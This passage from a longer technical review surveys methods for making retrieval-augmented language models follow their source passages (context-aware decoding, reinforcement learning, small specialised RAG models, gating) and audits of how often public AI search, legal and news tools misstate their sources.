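With ordinary decoding, the larger model followed the passage less often in three of the four families, which fits the worry that extra capability adds error. With the adjustment, the larger LLaMA slightly overtook the smaller one, although the adjustment removed none of its stored facts. Shi and colleagues concluded from a series of OPT models that larger models benefit more from the adjustment. Their table only partly supports this, since OPT gained 18.1 points at 13 billion parameters and 14.3 at 30 billion.

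The FLAN-T5 models followed most altered passages even without the change in decoding. They were the only models tested that had instruction training, which had included the question set behind this test. Training therefore seems to have done more than the change in decoding, and later results are consistent with this. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports that context-aware decoding lowered the score of the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 on all three parts of ConFiQA, for example from 49.0% to 38.1% on questions about a single altered fact. Zhang and colleagues found that the method slightly raised the same model's scores on three tests but lowered its score on a fourth, where some passages were irrelevant.

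Irrelevant passages can cause errors because the method amplifies every change in probability, including accidental ones. Suppose an employee asks for the legal minimum, which the model correctly remembers as 12 weeks. The search returns a page that asks staff to give 16 weeks' notice. The page lowers the probability of "12" from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises that of "16" from 0.02 to 0.15. Ordinary decoding still picks "12". With $\alpha = 1$, "12" scores 0.80² / 0.90, or 0.71, while "16" scores 0.15² / 0.02, or 1.13, so the employee gets the wrong number.

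Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, document errors of this kind. In one case, the passage correctly named Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore. The model gave his name under ordinary decoding, but with context-aware decoding and two later variants it answered Richard Harris, whom Gambon had replaced. Tao and Agrawal's remedy ignores the passage when it barely changes the probabilities and the model is confident without it. Otherwise, the remedy normally uses ordinary decoding with the passage, and it makes the contrastive adjustment for only 1% to 2% of tokens.

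This remedy scored 26 to 42 points higher than plain context-aware decoding on questions chosen to expose the problem. It did much less to undo the damage from misleading passages. On 100 questions paired with such passages, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 50% right without the passage, 29% with it, and 31% with both the passage and the remedy.

A strict interface should not correct all of these errors. One of the misleading passages dates the start of the Articles of Confederation to 1780, and Tao and Agrawal count the remembered answer, March 1, 1781, as correct. A help desk should instead follow its handbook over the model's memory. When the passage contains nothing useful, the remedy also answers from memory, but a strict interface should abstain.

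### Rewarding answers that follow the text

Reinforcement learning can change the model itself. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, needed questions that software could mark, so they collected about 30,000 facts from the database Wikidata and had GPT-4o write passages and questions around them. They trained on 10,000 questions of four kinds:

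- The passage states the answer plainly.
- The answer requires linking two to four facts.
- Several passages appear in random order, and the model has to find the relevant one.
- The passage contradicts a well-known fact.

The model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. The short answer earns a point if it matches the reference. To mark the long answer, the software replaces the original passage with it and gives the model the question again. For example, "Employees can take 18 weeks of parental leave" earns a point if the model can answer "18 weeks" from that sentence alone. The model earns a third point for using the right format.

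The check on the long answer was necessary. When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, models answered requests for summaries by copying fragments of the text. Their long answers scored 23.5 for quality, compared with 79.7 under the full method.

This reward gives no credit for a memorized answer that the passage contradicts, unlike the reward Jin and colleagues used to train models to search.

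Si and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals on 11 tests. The table gives two averages because the trained models had also learned to answer briefly.

| Model | Exact answers, before | Exact answers, after | Answer included, before | Answer included, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 47.7 | 70.3 | 57.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 49.0 | 68.0 | 60.2 | 72.4 |
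| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 47.3 | 75.5 | 61.2 | 77.2 |

Part of the improvement is only a change in answer format. On questions about unaltered facts, the original 14-billion-parameter model included the right answer in 61.4% of its responses but gave it in exactly the required form in only 0.8%. The averages that count a right answer anywhere in the response are therefore more informative, and they still rose by 12 to 16 points.

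By that measure, all three trained models scored higher than GPT-4o, which averaged 65.3. Their lead comes from the shorter tests, especially those with altered facts. On questions with ordinary search results, GPT-4o included the right answer 57.8% of the time and the trained Llama 51.7%. GPT-4o also made fewer unsupported statements than the trained Llama in summaries, simplified texts and long answers.

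The trained models answered common factual questions without a passage about as well as they had before training. This is the most useful result for the wider debate because it means developers can make a model of this size follow a given passage much more often without removing the learned facts that compete with it.

The training method mattered as well as the questions. Ordinary supervised training on the same 10,000 questions slightly lowered Llama's second average, to 56.4. When Si and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning but replaced the false passages with true ones, exact answers on the shorter tests averaged 62.6%, compared with 67.7% for the full method and 36.3% for the untrained model. Practice with false passages probably accounts for only a small part of the gain, even allowing for the change of format.

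### Small models built for reading

Pleias-RAG and OCC-RAG take specialised training much further. Both are families of very small models, each trained on more than three million examples generated by larger models.

Langlais and colleagues took 3,126,691 sets of excerpts from public documents, old books, scientific papers and websites. For each set, a language model wrote a question that one of the excerpts could answer. They shuffled the excerpts in half of the examples, because models otherwise learned to favour the first one. They paired about 5% of the examples with an unrelated question to teach refusal.

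The resulting models have 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, where the answer requires facts from two Wikipedia articles, they scored comparably to general models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The smaller of the two also made different mistakes from larger models. Of 864 questions that both a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama got wrong, it got 407 fully or partly right.

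Savkin and colleagues built OCC-RAG by training Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on about 3.25 million examples. Most of these, 2.78 million, are questions that need one fact from one passage. Another 262,000 need several facts from one passage, 165,000 need facts from several passages, and 43,000 have no answer in the passages. To write the questions that need several facts, the developers first turned the text into a network of linked facts and chose a path through it, which determined the right answer before a model wrote the question.

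For each question, OCC-RAG produces five sections:

1. **Query analysis** sets out what the question asks for.
2. **Source analysis** identifies the relevant passages, with their numbers and literal quotations.
3. **Reasoning** combines the facts.
4. **Status** declares the question answerable or unanswerable.
5. **Answer** gives the result or the words "Not enough information".

If asked about an employee who joined last month, the model would quote the 18 weeks from one page and the six-month rule from another. It would then have to label the question "answerable" before writing the answer.

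Savkin and colleagues compared the models with general ones of up to 32 billion parameters. The Qwen3 figures below are for its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The memorisation ratio is the measure from Longpre and colleagues' tests, and a lower figure means less reliance on memory. MuSiQue is harder than HotpotQA.

| Model | Followed altered facts | Memorisation ratio | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Abstained when it should |
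|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias-RAG, 1.2 billion | 37.3% | 25.3% | 48.5% | 15.0% | 21.9% |
| OCC-RAG, 0.6 billion | 79.9% | 5.2% | 57.6% | 36.6% | 86.9% |
| OCC-RAG, 1.7 billion | 81.4% | 5.0% | 60.9% | 38.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 70.4% | 8.3% | 60.9% | 30.7% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 77.6% | 6.9% | 70.3% | 43.9% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 75.8% | 8.5% | 71.4% | 49.3% | 87.0% |
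| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% | 8.0% | 69.6% | 51.0% | 71.1% |

OCC-RAG followed altered facts more often than any of the larger models, although its developers don't describe altering facts when building the training examples. On multi-step questions, the larger OCC-RAG model scored about 10 points below the largest Qwen3. On HotpotQA, it only matched the same-sized Qwen3 in thinking mode, whereas the smaller OCC-RAG model scored 57.6% against 41.8% for its Qwen3 counterpart. According to the model card for occ-ai's *OCC-RAG-1.7B*, training covered at most three steps of reasoning, and the model isn't meant for general conversation.

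The memorisation ratio shows how many errors come from stored facts. With a ratio of 5.0%, the larger OCC-RAG model gave the remembered answer to about 4% of the questions and another wrong answer, or none, to about 14%. For the largest Qwen3, the figures are about 7% and 17%. Most of the remaining errors in both models are therefore failures to read or reason correctly, and erasing the stored facts would not fix them.

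OCC-RAG matched much larger models on abstention, but the test may favour it. The unanswerable questions come from MuSiQue, and Savkin and colleagues took passages for their multi-step examples from MuSiQue's training set. A refusal also counts only if it includes the exact words "Not enough information", which may have lowered the scores of models such as Pleias-RAG that learned to refuse in other words.

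The kind of training examples probably matters too. Pleias-RAG learned to refuse when the question had nothing to do with the sources. OCC-RAG learned from passages that contained relevant evidence but lacked a necessary piece, such as a page on annual holiday when the question is about parental leave.

Large general models can also answer from the passage rather than from memory without this training. In the developers' de Gaulle example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama followed the text, as OCC-RAG did, while the 8-billion-parameter one answered from memory. Among the Qwen3 models, the memorisation ratio did not rise or fall steadily with size. Thinking mode lowered the ratio at every size, so reasoning helped these models keep to the altered text.

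### The cost of suppressing knowledge

Pushing a model to rely on its source text can create new errors. Zhang and colleagues distinguished between wrong answers caused by the model's memory and those caused by misreading the passage. They compared an unmodified system with one prompting method and one decoding method on two sets of questions with altered facts.

| Method | From memory, MuSiQue | Misread, MuSiQue | From memory, SQuAD | Misread, SQuAD |
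|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Prompting | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Decoding | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

Zhang and colleagues believe that suppressing a model's knowledge damages its understanding of the text. Some of the shift from memory errors to misreadings has a simpler explanation. If a model would have misread a passage anyway, stopping it from answering from memory only replaces one kind of error with another. This could account for all the new misreadings under prompting. Under decoding, however, misreadings on MuSiQue rose by 9.1 points while memory errors fell by only 6.3, so the method must have caused at least some new errors.

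Some of these methods also lowered accuracy when the passages contained no altered facts. Llama 3.1 got 95.2% of these SQuAD questions right with no special method, but 91.1% with context-aware decoding and 81.4% with a prompt that assigned it a role. On MuSiQue, the role prompt made it refuse to answer so often that its score fell from 84.0% to 38.3%. A help desk would see such cases constantly, since most handbook entries don't contradict what the model has learned.

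FaithfulRAG is designed to avoid these drawbacks by having the model first write out claims from its memory that are relevant to the question. The system then finds the parts of the retrieved text closest in meaning to those claims. In the leave example, the claim that parental leave lasts 12 weeks would lead the system to the handbook sentence about 18 weeks. The model answers from the selected parts, judges whether they are sufficient, adds more of the text if they are not, and works out a final answer.

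With Llama 3.1, this procedure raised average accuracy on four tests from 67.0% to 81.9%. It reduced errors from the model's memory by 6.8 points and misreadings by 1.6 points, and accuracy on unaltered passages rose slightly. Prompting the model to reason step by step alone gave an average of 64.8%. The procedure requires several extra calls to the model for each question, but a company can use it without access to the model's weights.

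*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* looks for the conflict inside the network, using a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. The classifier recognised conflicting statements in ConFiQA with 84% to 89% accuracy. The full system marks those statements and trains the model to pay more attention to them. With Llama 3.1, it got 87.7% of the questions with chains of altered facts exactly right, compared with 74.2% for the reinforcement learning method of Si and colleagues. But both systems were trained on other ConFiQA questions, and the first still scored 79.3% without its classifier.

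### Adjustable access to memory

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, leave the model's weights alone and add small adjustable gates. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, a part of the network that researchers associate with stored facts. A gate strengthens or weakens the block's output for each token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \alpha_\ell\,\text{FFN}_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad \alpha_\ell = 2\,\sigma(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

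where $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers that represents the current token as it enters the block in layer $\ell$, and $\text{FFN}_\ell$ is the block itself. The function $\sigma$ gives a number between 0 and 1, so $\alpha_\ell$ lies between 0 and 2. Every gate starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged, and reinforcement learning then adjusts only $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. In a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, these add up to 28,700 numbers.

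Larger models gained less. Across six sets of questions, the average score rose from 56.0 to 67.0 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, but only from 75.1 to 75.9 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, so an answer's format affects them too. On three of the sets, a reward for format alone produced more than half of the smaller model's gain.

The gates did little damage to the smaller model's other abilities. They lowered its MMLU score by 1.2 points, whereas retraining all its weights on the same examples lowered it by 5.1 points.

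SPARK trains a model to follow its text in some cases and its memory in others. In nearly half of the training examples, Li and colleagues paired a question the model could already answer with a misleading passage, and rewarded the model for giving the remembered answer. In the rest, they rewarded it for following a good passage when its memory was wrong. This suits web search better than a help desk, where a model with high confidence in the 12-week minimum might reject the handbook's 18 as a mistake. A company could train similar gates with a reward for following the passage every time, but the reported experiment did not test this.

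### The missing test on frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards.

| Method | What it requires | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the document | Control of the prompt | Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 |
| FaithfulRAG | Prompts and an embedding model | 8 billion parameters |
| Context-aware decoding | The model's token scores | 70 billion parameters |
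| Reinforcement learning on synthetic questions | Training the weights | 14 billion parameters |
| SPARK | Adding and training gates | 8 billion parameters |
| OCC-RAG | Training on 3.25 million examples | 1.7 billion parameters |

Of the methods covered here, only the plain instruction was tested on frontier models. Tao and Agrawal found that misleading passages caused GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 to get wrong some questions they had otherwise answered correctly, but could not apply their remedy because OpenAI's interface does not reveal the token scores it needs. Si and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without applying the training to them. The developers of frontier models could apply any of these methods themselves, and their ordinary instruction training may already have a similar effect.

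In the models that researchers could modify, training changed faithfulness far more than size did. Without special training, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters included the altered fact in 61%, 47%, 66% and 52% of their answers to ConFiQA questions. Reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's rate from 47% to 87%. A company that can train its own model therefore has little reason to choose a small one just to keep its answers faithful to the handbook. Cost is a better reason, because OCC-RAG can run on an ordinary desktop computer. The larger models in these tests were still better at questions that combine several handbook rules.

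## How often systems in public use misstate their sources

Most people who read answers written from retrieved text use a product whose model, prompt and training they can't change. Researchers can audit such a product by asking it questions and comparing its answers with the pages it cites. They usually can't see what else the search returned, so they can't measure faithfulness as precisely as they could in a laboratory test. If an answer takes a fact from one retrieved page and cites another, an auditor may count the fact as unsupported even though it was in the model's context.

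### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries of web pages, written by a version of Google's Gemini model, that appear above the ordinary search results. Google says more than 2 billion people see them. Petrova (2026) reported that about one in nine claims in the summaries lacked support in the cited sources. The article, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, appeared on the psychology news site PsyPost on 2 November.

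The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers entered 55,393 queries trending in the United States, and 7,583 produced an overview. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, broke the overviews into 98,020 single-fact claims and compared each with the text of the pages its overview cited.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
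|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support the claim only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to the one in nine. For example, one overview named AXS as a ticket seller for the Coachella festival, but no cited page mentioned AXS. Another described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although according to a cited page the spacecraft would only loop around it. A claim in the "omitted" row may still be true, like the help desk's comparison of its leave with the legal minimum.

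A typical reader sees a whole overview, which contains about 13 claims on average. In 58% of the overviews, at least one claim lacked support. If unsupported claims were spread evenly, about 78% of overviews with 13 claims would contain one, so they are probably concentrated in certain overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

The 11% is probably too high for this sample. The researchers' software did not read cited pages on YouTube, Reddit and other social platforms. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also cause false alarms, because a forecast page can change after Google writes the overview and before the software reads the page. In the climate category, where such queries dominate, only 48% of claims matched their sources. The checking seems fairly reliable,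 since two people reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts and overturned two, both for being too lenient.

Half of the queries were about sport, and only 74 overviews were about health, so the result may not hold for other kinds of search. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of a cited site had little to do with how well it supported the claims, so choosing more credible sites would not solve the problem by itself.

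### The same product on health questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Of the cited statements they could check, an estimated 56.7% had support in a cited page (95% interval 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

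In the spring study, 94.8% of health claims were supported, the highest share of any category. The two studies therefore give unsupported rates of about 5% and 43% for the same product and subject. Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions and the different software used to check answers. The questions probably explain only part of the gap, since the main results held for single questions of 44 words or fewer. Even for the questions they treated as least complex, those with few marking criteria, the software found support for only 52.2% of cited statements, compared with 46.3% for the most complex.

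Differences in method probably matter more. Xu and colleagues scored single facts, whereas the health study scored whole statements, which can fail because of one detail. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the overview cited. The health study looked for support in the pages attached to each statement, so a true statement with the wrong link could fail. Its classifier, HallOumi, was also stricter than people. It found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements, and the researchers raised the estimate to 56.7% after comparing 100 of its verdicts with human ones.

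To measure the quality of the advice, the health study also had GPT-4.1 mark each overview against criteria that doctors had written for that question. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim. How well the cited pages supported an overview had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score for accuracy and completeness, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others.

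One possible explanation is that the overviews come largely from the model's weights, with citations added afterwards. Another is that the cited pages are themselves outdated or at odds with medical consensus. Agnoli and colleagues can't tell which is right because they didn't compare the overviews with answers from the same model without retrieval. The missing correlation is also less surprising given that 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for omissions, which can't be found by checking the statements an overview does contain.

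### Legal research tools

Lawyers need citations they can use in court, and vendors have sold retrieval as a way to provide them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial tools with 202 questions between March and May 2024. A journal published the study in 2025.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect, meaning it contained a false statement about the law, or misgrounded, meaning it was right but cited a source that did not support it. A misgrounded answer might correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

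| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with nearly half for both Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

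Magesh and colleagues' definition of hallucination includes some answers that are faithful to their context. If a tool retrieves an overruled case and summarises it accurately, they count the answer as a hallucination because it misstates current law.

The vendors defined "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and when it released a new version after the test, it said that this promise applied to the citations and that it did not promise perfection. A link to a real case meets that standard even if the case contradicts the answer. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another used it for any plausible but completely false answer. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research before the first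 results came out and granted access afterwards.

The questions were deliberately difficult, and some contained false premises, so the rates are not estimates of how often the tools mislead lawyers in daily work. But they are strong evidence against the claim that retrieval had eliminated the problem. The rates are more than two years old and don't cover the new version of Lexis+ AI.

### Conversations with web search

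*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) later tested general models with web search on many of the same legal questions, along with questions on medical guidelines, research papers and programming, for a total of 950. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three answers. The instructions required citations for factual claims. A claim counted as hallucinated if its reference was wrong or if the source did not support it. For programming, an answer failed if it used a package or function that does not exist.

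| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | Off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | On | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced errors a great deal on medical and research questions but made little difference to GPT-5.2 on legal ones. The legal rates look similar to Westlaw's 33%, but the HalluHard figures are shares of claims and Westlaw's is a share of whole answers. At 33% per claim, most answers with several claims would contain at least one hallucination. (The tests also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that Westlaw's tool was better.)

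With search on, the models usually identified a real source correctly. On research questions, only 6.4% of GPT-5.2's claims had a wrong reference, but 51.6% included content that the source did not support. In one example, a claim cited the right paper for the SimpleQA questions but said they covered time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would not have revealed the error.

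Part of the difference between the two models may come from their choice of sources. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, but the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved, so GPT-5.2 may have been describing papers from a summary and its own memory. Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages, which the models could read in full.

Errors also carried over from one answer to the next. Outside programming, hallucinations became more common in later answers, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again. On a help desk, an employee who received the 12-week figure in the first answer might get a second answer based on it.

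### News answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a test of AI assistants on current affairs. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of four assistants. The assistants produced the answers in 14 languages in May and June 2025. The journalists looked for false information, poor sourcing, opinion presented as fact, added value judgements and missing context.

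| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant problems would be about 34%. A sourcing problem could mean that the source did not support the answer, that the answer gave no source, or that nobody could verify the source, so the category is much broader than misreading a page. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of all answers.

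The questions began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This extra instruction may have led to more sourcing problems than ordinary questions would. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want regulators to hold AI companies to account. Still, the problems varied plausibly with the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll was changing as reports came in, so an accurate quotation from an older article could give the wrong number.

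The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including some that individual broadcasters had added. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study, published in February 2025, to 37%.

Both figures describe products from 2025 or earlier. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

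### Kinds of error

The audits group errors differently, but most errors fit one of the following kinds. The legal study offers the most detail because the tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answers.

| Kind of error | Example | Closest available figure |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing suitable | Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong" doctrine from a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated concept | Contributed to 20–47% of hallucinated legal answers, depending on the tool |
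| The answer relied on a source that did not apply | Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case on tax court deadlines | Contributed to 23–38% of hallucinated legal answers |
| The model misread the source | Westlaw's tool attributed a defendant's statement to the court | Reasoning errors contributed to 28–61% of hallucinated legal answers; 2.7% of claims in AI Overviews contradicted a cited page |
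| The model added a detail | An AI Overview advised keeping a child awake after a bump on the head | At most 7.0% of claims in the spring study of AI Overviews |
| The answer cited the wrong source | Gemini quoted a satirical radio programme but linked to a newspaper's video that contained none of the quoted material | 6–7% of research claims in HalluHard with search on |

Poor retrieval was the most common cause of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, contributing to 47% of them, while 61% of Westlaw's involved a mistake in reasoning. These percentages overlap with those for other causes because one answer could have several. Better search would probably help Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool would gain more from a model that interprets cases more accurately, because it often retrieved relevant cases but misread them, sometimes reporting the opposite of what the court had decided. This is some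 evidence against limiting a model to language skill, since telling a litigant's argument from the court's decision takes legal knowledge as well as grammar.

The figure for added details is the least certain. When no cited page mentions a claim, the model may have taken it from its weights, from a retrieved page the overview did not cite, or from Google's structured data. Only the first would be an error caused by stored knowledge. HalluHard does not separate added details from misreadings, because it counts both as content the source does not support.

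### Comparisons with people and with weaker models

None of these audits gave lawyers, doctors or journalists the same questions to answer. That makes the rates harder to judge, because people misstate sources too. A tool that hallucinates in 17% of its answers would be a poor substitute for a lawyer who does so in 2%, but might be acceptable beside one who does so in 15%. (Both rates for lawyers are invented.)

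People marking the same answers in these audits sometimes disagreed. In the legal study, a second marker agreed with the first on 85.4% of a sample of answers. In HalluHard, two people agreed on whether the source supported the content for 92.5% of claims. Small differences between products may therefore come from the marking.

The audits also can't show whether a less capable model would have made fewer errors. Each rate measures a whole product, which combines a search engine, a document collection, a prompt, a model and often separate citation software. An outside researcher can't replace the model and keep everything else the same. For example, Gemini's very high rate of sourcing problems in the news study could come from the model or from how the product attaches links.

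Magesh and colleagues compared the legal tools with GPT-4, which hallucinated more often than any of them. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so its underlying model may have been similar. But GPT-4 answered without documents, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of retrieval and the vendors' other engineering.

HalluHard comes closer by comparing models of different sizes from the same developer. Without search, the average rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 65.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. This is good evidence that more capable models make fewer errors when they answer and cite from memory, where stored knowledge clearly helps. But Fan and colleagues ran only GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 with search on, so they did not test whether a smaller model would follow the pages it found more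 closely than a larger one.

A rough calculation with the AI Overviews figures shows what such a test would need to measure. Suppose a weaker model had less knowledge to add, which halved the share of claims that no cited page mentions from 7.0% to 3.5%. It would still make more errors overall if it also misread pages more often, raising the share of claims that contradict a cited page from 2.7% to more than 6.2%. Contradictions usually do more harm than true additions, so the weaker model could be the worse choice even if that share stayed below 6.2%.
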